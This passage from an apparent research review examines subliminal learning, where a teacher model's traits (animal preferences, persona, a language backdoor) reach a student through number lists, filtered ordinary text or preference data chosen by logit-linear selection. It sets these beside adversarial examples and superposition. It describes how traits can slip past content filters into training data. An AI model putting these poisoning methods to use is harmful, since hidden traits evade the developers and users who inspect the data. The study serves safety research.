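Amir Zur and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the trait passes through entangled tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or group of digits that a language model treats as one unit. A model's last layer computes scores for many thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so raising one token's score also changes others. In their example, a model that is more likely to write "owl" is also more likely to write "087". A teacher with a preference for owls would then write "087" more often, and training on "087" would make the student more likely to write "owl".

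Simon Schrodi and colleagues left the entangled tokens out of the training data, and the trait still passed to the student. Blank and colleagues add that entanglement does not explain how the preference spreads to other questions. Their student often named the cat as its favourite animal but never as its least favourite. If training had only made the word "cat" more likely, it should have become a more common answer to both questions.

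Schrodi and colleagues instead trace the signal to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different traits would continue the same list differently. If a list so far reads "412, 5", the next digit helps identify the teacher when one that loves cats would write 3 and one that loves owls would write 8, but it holds little information when both would write 3. The trait no longer passed on when Schrodi and colleagues excluded these positions from the student's loss. This locates the signal in the data but does not explain why copying those digits should give a student a favourite animal.

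The signal may be simpler in some models, where the frequency of each number can carry much of the trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists. They then built new lists by drawing each number at random in proportion to those counts, regardless of the request or the preceding numbers. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the original effect in versions of Pythia-160M, a small research model, but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo-1B models. Cloud and colleagues and Schrodi and colleagues had found that related changes to the data removed most of the effect in models further trained as chat assistants.

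Training on a teacher's probabilities can pass on traits in a more obvious way. Tang and colleagues also had a student write text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The text never mentioned animals, but a teacher that preferred bears ranked bear-related tokens among its ten most likely more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. Removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Much of this signal was easy to see in the teacher's higher probabilities for bear-related tokens.

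### Adding noise to the weights

These accounts do not settle why a liking for owls should change a teacher's numbers in the first place. The link could have a meaning, as when a model that loves cats writes more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. It could also be an accident of the weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tried to decide between these by adding random noise to every weight matrix $W$ they could disturb without making the model incoherent:

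$$W\leftarrow W+\sigma\,\mathrm{std}(W)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\mathrm{std}(W)$ is the standard deviation of the matrix's entries, and each entry of $\varepsilon$ is a random draw from a bell curve. The value of $\sigma$ was 0.10 for Google's Gemma 2B and 0.15 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The teacher and student shared the same noisy weights. Hadley and Gultepe reasoned that noise should weaken the effect if it depends on meaningful links, which noise drowns out, and strengthen it if it depends on accidental links, which noise adds. With noise, the rise in preference for the teacher's animal was 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, averaged over ten draws of the noise. The noise alone barely changed either model's preferences.

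This favours accidental links, but noise might also make a model easier to change by fine-tuning in general, which would strengthen the effect whatever the links were. Giving the teacher and student different noise would distinguish the two explanations, since only shared noise can add links that both models have. Hadley and Gultepe mention this variant but did not run it.

### Steering vectors

Another way to give a model a trait is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state as it processes text. Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt acts much like a steering vector and that the student learns to imitate it. They computed a teacher vector, the average change that the cat prompt makes to the model's internal state while it handles requests for numbers, and a student vector from the change that fine-tuning makes. The two vectors became closely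 aligned during training, but the vector from a student trained on ordinary numbers aligned little with the teacher's.

Interventions support a causal role for the teacher vector. When Blank and colleagues removed it while the teacher was writing its numbers, students no longer picked up the trait. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the trait. The vector also helps explain why preferences for some animals transfer and others do not. Across 16 animals, the effect of steering the original model correlated at 0.75 with how strongly students acquired the preference. Students acquired no preference for the four animals where steering had no effect.

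This would fill part of the gap in the theorem. If a prompt behaves like a vector added inside the model, then a small change of weights can copy the difference between the teacher and the student. But evidence from other experiments is mixed.

Hadley and Gultepe compared students of prompted teachers with students of steered teachers. In students of steered teachers, the change closely matched the teacher's steering vector and peaked at the layer where they had applied it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such match, even when they acquired the preference just as strongly. Part of the disagreement with Blank and colleagues could come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe used the model's internal state when asked to talk about an animal, while Blank and colleagues used the change caused by the prompt itself. But Hadley and Gultepe also ran a test that doesn't depend on this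 choice, in which they froze the student's weights and trained a new steering vector directly on the numbers. This transmitted the trait from steered teachers but not from prompted ones. They placed the new vector at a single layer, whereas Blank and colleagues added theirs at every layer in some tests. Reproducing a prompt's effect may require vectors at several layers.

A single vector does not capture more complex traits. Dubiński and colleagues optimised a steering vector for the random-network task. On inputs within the training range, it matched the subliminal student, explaining 39% of the variance. Outside that range, it explained only 11%, compared with 29% for the student. In the MNIST experiment, a student that could change only its biases (the constants added at each layer) stayed near 10% accuracy. Blank and colleagues conclude that their account covers language models but not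 the MNIST network.

### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Todd Nief and colleagues questioned how general the whole effect is. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 lists at many LoRA ranks. The cat preference peaked at rank 8, where 39.0% of answers named the cat, compared with 10.7% at rank 2 and 1.2% at rank 256. The wolf preference peaked at rank 32 and the eagle preference at rank 128. Full fine-tuning did not pass on any of these preferences. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning in three models.

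Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank. Feng and colleagues reproduced that group's curve, then tuned the learning rate separately for each rank because low ranks need larger steps. The peak disappeared, and the effect was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 lists, 87% of answers named the cat at rank 1, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning.

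More data removed the remaining difference. With 500,000 different lists, students at every rank they tested acquired a strong cat preference, and so did a fully fine-tuned student. For owls, full fine-tuning on a million lists gave 86%. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times was much less effective at high ranks. Tang and colleagues independently found the effect with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M. LoRA is therefore not necessary, although it greatly reduces the amount of data needed.

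Feng and colleagues explain this through regularisation, meaning any constraint that favours simple solutions over complicated ones. A student can fit a small set of lists by memorising them or by making one simple change that reproduces the teacher's habits. A low rank leaves less room for memorising, and a large data set makes it harder. If this explanation is right, other constraints should have the same effect. When Feng and colleagues added a penalty on large weights to rank-128 students trained on 10,000 lists, the share of cat answers rose from 0% to about 80%.

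The fully fine-tuned owl student also seems to have learned something simple. Its change was spread over many directions, but Feng and colleagues kept only the eight strongest in each weight matrix, scaled them up to the size of the original change, and still got the full 86%. For more complex traits, a very low rank can be too restrictive. The French backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, so a peak at intermediate ranks can be real when the trait needs several directions.

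These figures show a stronger effect than would occur in practice, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that passed on the trait most strongly. Somebody training a useful model would choose the one that best predicts new data. When the researchers used that criterion instead, models still picked up the cat and dolphin preferences at low ranks, but hardly picked up the owl and dog preferences at any rank. The effect is not an artefact of LoRA, but it may not appear in an ordinary training run.

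Studies similarly disagree about which optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, can pass on the trait. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did not pass it on and that an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight was necessary. Nief and colleagues and Tang and colleagues found that plain gradient descent works. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, it worked with 100,000 different lists but not with 10,000 repeated ones, which suggests that the amount of data again partly explains the disagreement.

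### Dependence on the system prompt

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appears only if the student has the same system prompt in training and testing, and this finding has held up better. They trained one student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

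They also switched the LoRA correction on and off for individual tokens. Applying it only to the word "Qwen" in the default prompt recovered most of the effect, while leaving out only that word removed most of it. The student had apparently attached the trait to text that appeared in every training example. When the system prompt was empty, the effect moved to the formatting markers that surround each message.

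Feng and colleagues tested their students under the same default prompt used in training, so their results provide no evidence about this limitation. A test with a different system prompt could miss a trait that a student has acquired.

### The conflict over Llama 3.1

Nief and colleagues found almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B at any LoRA rank they tried, but Hadley and Gultepe used the same model and found one of the strongest effects reported. Their students of prompted teachers named the target animal almost 100% of the time.

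| | Nief and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe |
|---|---|---|
| Training lists | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Passes through the data | 3 | 2 |
| Lists per training step | 66 | 12 |
| Training steps | about 455 | 5,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| LoRA rank | many | 8 |
| Choice of settings | same for every model | tuned for Llama |
| Animals | cat, eagle, wolf | eight animals |

Hadley and Gultepe trained their students on three times as many different lists as Nief and colleagues did, and for about eleven times as many steps. Their learning rate was half as large, but this offsets only a small part of the difference. They also tuned their settings for Llama, while Nief and colleagues used the same settings throughout. Data and learning rate strongly affect Qwen, so Nief and colleagues probably trained their Llama students too little, or with unsuitable settings, for the trait to appear.

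The number of lists cannot be the whole explanation, because Blank and colleagues found the effect in Llama 3.1 with LoRA and only 10,000 lists. Unlike Nief and colleagues, they multiplied the LoRA correction by four, which allowed larger changes at the same learning rate. Nobody has yet run both recipes on the same lists, which would show whether the data or the training settings account for the missing effect.

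## Which other models can read the signal

In the subliminal learning experiments described so far, the teacher and student had the same base model. Replacing the student with an unrelated model helps show what kind of signal the data contain. If the signal is a pattern in the data, any model trained on the same kind of data and task should be able to use it. If it depends on particular weights, only models with similar weights should respond. The same test works for adversarial perturbations, so transfer between models distinguishes these two kinds of signal better than visibility or spatial frequency does.

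### Attacks that carry over to other classifiers

Adversarial perturbations computed for one classifier often fool others, including classifiers with a different architecture and separately collected training images. Ilyas and colleagues explain this by arguing that two networks that learn the same task from similar photographs will probably learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses a feature for one network also reverses it for the other.

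If this explanation is right, architectures that learn more from one network's adversarial examples should also be easier to fool with that network's attacks. Ilyas and colleagues built a permuted-label set with a ResNet-50, a common type of image classifier, and trained networks of five architectures on it. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary classifiers of each architecture. The attacks succeeded more often against the architectures that had reached higher accuracy on unaltered test images.

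Five architectures are a small sample, and an architecture similar to ResNet-50 might do well on both measures because of its design rather than patterns in the photographs. A better test keeps the architecture fixed and changes the perturbation.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that do not transfer. An ordinary attack lowers the classifier's loss for the target class, which can also add real features of that class. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, for instance, so an attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks $f_i$ with the same architecture as the attacked network $f$ but different random starting weights, and searched for a perturbed image $x'$ that minimises

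$$L(f,x',y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i,x',y)\right]$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the target class, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the true class $y$. Nakkiran then tested the perturbed CIFAR-10 images on a new network.

Nakkiran also built permuted-label sets from both kinds of attack and trained new networks on them. The last two columns of the table give those networks' accuracy on unaltered test images, measured first against the true labels and then against the labels shifted by one class.

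| Attack | Fools attacked network | Fools new network | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The non-transferring attacks fooled the original network almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes. Instead, it learned the misleading link between each image's visible content and its shifted label. Engstrom and colleagues report that this data set falls on the trend line from the five architectures, which is further evidence that transfer and learnable features are connected.

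Part of the drop could come from how Nakkiran built the perturbations. The second term of the loss keeps features of the target class out of the image, but it also strengthens features of the true class. In a permuted-label set, those features predict the shifted label, so training also pushes the new network to link them to the wrong class. A random-label set avoids this problem because the original class has no connection with the assigned label. But a new network also learned almost nothing from the random-label set, described earlier, that Crawford and colleagues built from adversarial bugs, so the shifted labels are probably not the main cause.

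Nakkiran also gives an example of how a flaw specific to one network can arise. The task is to distinguish black squares from white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But after a network had trained on 10,000 squares until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, changes of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. Its weakness came from memorising the wrong labels, not from a fragile pattern that distinguishes black from white.

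### Learning from wrong labels

Eric Wallace proposed another explanation for why networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial examples: the labels come from a trained model and carry information about it, so training on them is a form of distillation. The first experiment in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) uses no perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it labelled wrongly. A new network trained on those images and their wrong labels still classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

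The second experiment changed the subject of the images as well. Wallace trained a network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and used it to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels then recognised 91.0% of real test digits. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when Wallace adjusted the clothing pictures to match the average brightness and contrast of the digits.

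Engstrom and colleagues reply that their experiments also worked between different architectures. The weights of one architecture have no direct counterpart in another, so they argue that the new network must be learning features, as they had claimed, rather than copying weights. They say a network trained on Wallace's mislabelled photographs also learns features. For example, a half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field as a frog. A new network that learns the same association will be right about many real frogs.

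The hardest of Wallace's results to explain this way comes from a small experiment. He gave random labels to 32 random points on a plane, trained a network on them, and trained a second network only on adversarial examples of the first. The second network correctly labeled 23 of the original 32 points. Random labels contain no general pattern, so it must have recovered part of the first network's decision boundary. Engstrom and colleagues answer that a few points can determine a simple boundary but not that of a large network. They also cite Nakkiran's images, which carry the labels that the attacked network gives them, as ordinary adversarial examples do, yet a new network learns almost nothing useful from them. The presence or absence of shared features explains this difference, while calling both cases distillation does not.

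Wallace is right that perturbations are unnecessary and that the information passes through a trained model. But Engstrom and colleagues better explain what that information is. Wallace's photographs also contain visible features, such as green backgrounds, so his result provides little evidence about non-robust features in particular.

In both Wallace's clothing experiment and the MNIST experiment on subliminal learning, a student learned about digits from images that contained none. The MNIST student learned to recognise them by matching three spare outputs on random noise. Wallace's student could start from new random weights because its ten labels stood for the same digits in both networks. The spare outputs have no such shared meaning, and the theorem behind the MNIST experiment requires the teacher and student to share their starting weights. Distillation can therefore pass on information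 that any suitable network can use, as well as information that only a closely related network can use.

### Number lists and unrelated students

Cloud and colleagues found that number lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on the teacher's traits to students based on the same model, but not to students based on Qwen2.5. Transfer was also unreliable between different GPT models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI trained these two from the same checkpoint, a saved stage of a model's training. If so, the exception fits the pattern that traits transfer reliably only between closely related models.

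The rule also held for letter counting in a test by Dubiński and colleagues. A Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved a Qwen student, but a student based on Nemotron, a model from another developer, reached only 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training on the task raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it could learn to count letters.

Blank and colleagues attribute this dependence to steering vectors, which they regard as the source of the effect. They extracted vectors for ten traits from Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Adding a model's own vector reliably helped it predict text the same model had written under the matching trait prompt. Across the two models, the vectors helped less, and OLMo's vectors made Qwen's number lists harder to predict. Across two versions of OLMo-3-7B, the vectors helped with both numbers and ordinary text. So a steering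 vector for owls may have similar effects on what two models say about animals but different effects on the numbers they write. The test measured how well models predict text rather than what they learn from training on it, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

### Weak transfer between unrelated models

Larger experiments have since found exceptions. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 student on one million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Qwen students trained on the same lists did so in 57% to 80% of theirs. The Llama result comes from one training run per setting, but runs with 200,000 lists showed the same gap. Simon Schrodi and colleagues had also reported some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen.

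Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic test. They used small models whose pretraining they could compare, varying the starting weights, the order of the training data, the training text, model size and architecture. Some published models that were supposed to have different starting weights actually shared them, so the researchers retrained two. They trained thousands of students on number lists and compared each student's probability of naming the target animal with the highest probability among the controls. The table gives the share of students that exceeded every control and the median rise in probability among only those students.

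| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
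| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every condition produced far more of these students than chance would, so transfer doesn't require shared starting weights, although it is much stronger within a single model. In OLMo, sharing the training text gave slightly more transfer than sharing the starting weights. Transfer may therefore depend more on how similar two models are after pretraining than on whether they started from the same weights.

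The medians leave out every student that failed to exceed the controls, so they overstate the typical effect. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to appear after long training that damaged the student's general ability to predict text. Transfer between different OLMo models still occurred with little of this damage.

Two models may share a signal even if a transfer test between them fails. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different stages of Pythia's pretraining and found that some stages made good teachers but poor students. A formula that multiplied a teacher's strength by a student's responsiveness, with a correction for how close the two stages were, explained about 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer. Swapping the teacher and student could also greatly change how much transferred between different models. The Nemotron result might therefore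 reflect an unresponsive student, and a test with Nemotron as both teacher and student would help show whether it does.

Transfer was much more common when students trained on a teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired a stronger preference from the other model than from a teacher built from the student's own base model. But this method can expose a student to raised probabilities for words such as "bear", which mean much the same in any model. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss. Almost nothing then passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, so the transfer between them had depended mostly on the animal names. Part of the effect remained when the teacher and student were the same model.

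### Ordinary text that many models can use

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports strong transfer between model families through short answers to ordinary requests. The teachers favoured a particular person, country or religion, and filters removed answers that referred to it. Students trained on the remaining answers from a Gemma 3 teacher still acquired the preference. In one set of tests, students were asked about their favourites. Llama 3.1 named Ronald Reagan in 74% of answers, Qwen3 in 96%, and Gemma 4, from the same developer as the teacher, in only 6%. For Catholicism, the figures were 40% for Llama 3.1, 12% for Qwen3 and 38% for Gemma 4. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the preference never named either target.

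Models close to the teacher had no advantage in these results, though they usually do with number lists. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations between a subject and certain ways of writing. This explanation fits the finding that transfer was stronger when open-ended requests gave the teacher more freedom in its wording.

Feng and colleagues found direct evidence of such associations in the Catholicism data. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment", which suggests the religion without naming it. When they checked a sample with a different AI judge, it rejected about half of the answers with such words and 2% of the others. They then generated new data, filtered it with this judge, and trained students on it at LoRA rank 1. These students named Catholicism about half as often. Feng and colleagues also cite follow-up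 work in which people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the data.

Phantom transfer therefore resembles the leakage of robust features in image classifiers more than the owl experiment. A slightly bluer dog and slightly more frequent use of the word "reverence" are both faint traces of something people would recognise if it were stronger. The data in the owl experiment had no words that could carry such traces, and the experiment's strongest effects occur when the teacher and student share a base model.

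### Selecting data instead of generating them

A hidden effect does not even require a teacher to write anything. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with an existing preference data set, which contains pairs of answers to the same request and records which answer is better. They select pairs from it by a method called logit-linear selection. For a system prompt $s$, such as one about loving owls, a request $p$ and an answer $r$, a model $M$ gives the score

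$$\Delta_{p,r}=\log\Pr_M[r\mid s,p]-\log\Pr_M[r\mid p]$$

The score is positive if the system prompt makes the answer more likely. For each pair, they subtract the worse answer's score from the better answer's score and keep the pairs with the highest differences. They then train a student on these pairs without the system prompt. In their experiments, students acquired animal preferences, took on a different persona, or replied in a language that never appeared in the selected data.

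The method rests on a simplified view of language models, in which the log-probability of an answer is approximately the product of two vectors:

$$\log\Pr_M[r\mid s,p]\approx\langle\psi(p,r),\phi(s)\rangle$$

Here $\phi(s)$ and $\psi(p,r)$ are vectors with around 10,000 dimensions. The first represents the system prompt, and the second represents the request and answer. The score measures how far an example points in the direction $\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)$, where $\phi(\varnothing)$ represents the absence of a system prompt. Most examples have nothing to do with owls but still point slightly towards or away from that direction. Selection keeps those that point towards it, and their small effects add up. Suppose each example moves a student 0.02 units in the owl direction on average, with random variation of 1 unit. After 10,000 examples, the average movement totals 200 units, while the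 random part is typically about 100.

Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes on this work, apply the same reasoning to number lists. If a teacher writes its answers under the owl prompt, the average score of those answers cannot be negative, because it is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Sampling from the prompted teacher therefore has roughly the same effect as selecting from existing data.

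Whether another model responds depends on $\psi$. Syla and Li assume that different models represent requests and answers in approximately the same way, so hidden effects should sometimes transfer. Aden-Ali and colleagues report that a subset selected with one model also works on models from other families, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes this as a difference from classical subliminal learning. Feng and colleagues also found the effect with logit-linear selection, but they selected the data with the student model itself, so their experiments do not test transfer.

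The assumption that models represent data in the same way cannot hold equally well for all data. If it held for number lists, a Llama student should have responded to the Qwen teacher's lists about as strongly as a Qwen student did, but it responded less. Ordinary text may carry the signal between models better because models learn similar word associations from human writing, while their associations between animals and three-digit numbers are mostly accidental.

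In this view, number lists, phantom transfer and logit-linear selection could all work by adding up many small effects on a student. The signals would still differ, because some depend on associations that many models share and others on associations specific to one model. Feng and colleagues consider it an open question whether they have a common mechanism. Training unrelated students on matched text and numbers from one teacher would help measure how much of each signal depends on shared associations.

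### Four groups of readers

HiDDeN's decoder and CycleGAN's second generator can read the encodings hidden in images because each was trained together with the network that produces them. Two networks trained this way can develop a code of their own that need not correspond to any pattern in ordinary photographs, and the networks do not have to be related.

The table groups the cases by which models are known to respond to the signal. "Many models" means models trained for a suitable task, because adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks that learned from images in different ways.

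| Signal | Known readers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial perturbations | Many models | They fooled a new network 52% to 83% of the time |
| Wrong labels from a trained classifier | Many models | New networks with random starting weights learned the task |
| Preferences in filtered ordinary text | Many models | Students from several families acquired them |
| Preference data chosen by logit-linear selection | Many models | The same subset worked on several families |
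| Traits in number lists | Mainly relatives | Unrelated models usually showed weak effects or none |
| Letter counting in unrelated answers | Relatives, in the one comparison made | The Qwen student improved but the Nemotron student did not |
| Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations | The attacked network only | They fooled a new network less than 2% of the time |
| CycleGAN's hidden photographs | A partner trained jointly | The partner generator reconstructed details missing from the visible map |
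| HiDDeN's messages | A partner trained jointly | The decoder learned the code along with the encoder |

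## Superposition as a possible common cause

Adversarial perturbations and traits in number lists affect different sets of models, but they could have a common cause. If a network stores unrelated features in overlapping directions, a small change to an image might activate the wrong class, and a liking for owls might change which numbers a model writes.

### How overlapping features interfere

A layer of a network holds its information as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many features seem to correspond to directions in this space, so that the further the point lies in the "fur" direction, the more strongly the layer represents fur. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks with more features than dimensions. Their toy model compresses a list $x$ of $n$ feature values into $m$ numbers and then tries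 to recover it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

Each column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction for one feature. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $b$ is a list of adjustable constants. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

When every feature is always active, a model with 20 features and five dimensions represents the five most important ones at right angles to each other and ignores the rest. As sparsity rises, it represents more features, in directions that overlap. The overlap then causes little error because few features are active at once, and a negative $b$ can push small false readings below zero, where the ReLU sets them to zero. Without the ReLU, the model never represents more than five features.

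If every direction has length 1, the reading of feature $i$ before the ReLU and $b$ is

$$W_i\cdot h=x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}x_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)$$

The sum is the interference from the other features. Suppose 100 directions are spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps of any one direction with all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. Its squared overlap with itself is 1, so the other 99 add up to 4, and a typical overlap is about √(4/99) ≈ 0.2. One other feature with a value of 1 therefore moves the reading by about 0.2, which the model can usually filter out.

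An attacker can change all 100 values together. For a change of L2 size $e$, the largest possible effect on the reading is

$$e\sqrt{1+4}\approx 2.24\,e$$

Without overlap, the effect would be $e$. To get the larger effect, the attacker changes each value in proportion to its overlap with the target. The target's own value changes by only $0.45e$, and each of the others typically changes by $0.09e$. Most of the perturbation is therefore in features unrelated to the target.

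Elhage and colleagues computed attacks of this kind for each feature in their toy model, limited them to 10% of the average input size, and used the most damaging one. The model's vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily help, because overlapping directions can be the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are other good explanations.

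### The case for adversarial examples

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They first trained 30 models on data of different sparsity. Sparser data produced more superposition and greater vulnerability, except for a dip where the models arranged features in opposite pairs. They then trained models adversarially, on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs, which reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

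The robust models often resisted attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that how the directions are arranged matters as well as the number of features. Their first experiment has a confounder, because changing the sparsity alters the data as well as the superposition. They argue that this should work against their result, since a model with fewer active features should be harder to attack.

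Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) intervened more directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input to their toy classifier contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. They could recalculate this answer after any perturbation, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one. With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack was 75.8% for four classes and 11.1% for eight. When they kept one class's direction at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes left that class's inputs unchanged.

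These experiments make a good case that superposition can cause vulnerability in small networks. The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. No one has a method for raising or lowering superposition in a network like ResNet18, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces it. As a proxy for superposition, they used the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. More superposition should raise this error, because the dictionary has more features to cover and is more likely to mix them up.

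When the autoencoder used the same number of directions per input, its reconstruction error was lower for more robust versions of ResNet18. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than less superposition. But adversarial training might also confine a layer's activity to fewer dimensions, which would make it easier to reconstruct even if the number of features per dimension stayed the same.

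They also found that a multi-step attack raised the average number of active dictionary features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. Interference would cause an increase like the first, but so might any input that differs enough from the autoencoder's training data.

### Which features adversarial training removes

Superposition and non-robust features could be two parts of one explanation. Elimadi (2026) suggests in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to fit into the same space. Using Gorton and Lewis's toy model, Elimadi labelled 30 of the 100 features robust and multiplied their values by 6.0, then labelled the other 70 non-robust and multiplied theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels, while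 ordinary training dropped none at the two highest.

The match partly results from how the data was constructed. The attacker could change each input by 10% of the average input size, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 across these sparsity levels. That is easily enough to overwrite a weak feature, which never exceeds 0.2, but an active strong feature has a value of about 5 or 6. Dropping a weak feature also adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, compared with up to 36 for a strong one. A model that has to drop some features will therefore drop the weak ones first.

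The comparison with ordinary training still shows that the attack, not the low amplitude alone, made the model drop these features. But Elimadi chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already dropping more features than ordinary training. The toy model also has no classes and only has to copy its input, whereas Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature by its correlation with a label. The result supports a plausible link between the two explanations but does not establish that adversarial training removes the same kind of feature from an image classifier.

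### The case for subliminal learning

The parallel argument for language models comes from *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition*, an August 2025 blog post that its author marks as work in progress. The post uses a toy model with 20 features and five dimensions, and controls superposition through sparsity. In the first version, the student learns from the teacher's outputs for every feature except one. The student learns nothing about the missing feature without superposition, but at a sparsity of 0.99 it represents that feature as strongly as the teacher does.

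The second version follows Cloud and colleagues' digit experiment, in which the student trains only on spare outputs. Without superposition, the spare outputs are effectively zero and the student learns no clear pattern. At very high sparsity, the student recovers about 30% to 50% of the strength of the teacher's other features.

Suppressing superposition therefore suppresses transfer in both versions, but the first result follows almost directly from the design. When the missing feature is active, it affects the other outputs only through its overlaps with them. The student can work out the feature's direction from the false readings these overlaps produce, but if the overlaps are zero, the outputs contain no information about that direction.

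A student could in principle do this from any starting weights, because the overlaps fix the arrangement of the directions up to a rotation. In contrast, training on number lists mostly affects students that share the teacher's base model. The toy model shows how interference can carry information about a feature missing from the student's loss, but it does not explain this dependence on the base model.

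The author also tested two of Google's Gemma 2 language models. In the detailed results, subliminal learning occurred in the 9B model but not in the smaller 2B model. The post's summary states the reverse, probably by mistake, since the later analysis uses the 9B model and the author treats the finding as a sign that the effect grows with model size. Two models are too few to show such a trend. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes the effect as noisy and limited to some open models and settings. Hadley and Gultepe found it in the original Gemma 2B, which is about the same size as the Gemma 2 model that did not show it.

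In the 9B model, number lists from animal-loving teachers activated more autoencoder features than ordinary lists did, but few of these features concerned animals. A steering vector computed from the dog teacher's lists had little in common with one computed from contrasting answers about liking dogs, with cosine similarities of −0.05 and 0.15 at two layers. The author also expected the autoencoder's error to rise, but the post describes the increase as statistically insignificant in one place and significant in another.

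These observations fit superposition, but they also fit other accidental links between numbers and animals. The experiment in which noise in the weights strengthened transfer has the same limitation. Hadley and Gultepe list feature compression as one possible source of accidental links, along with random starting weights and rounding errors.

### Overlap in the output layer

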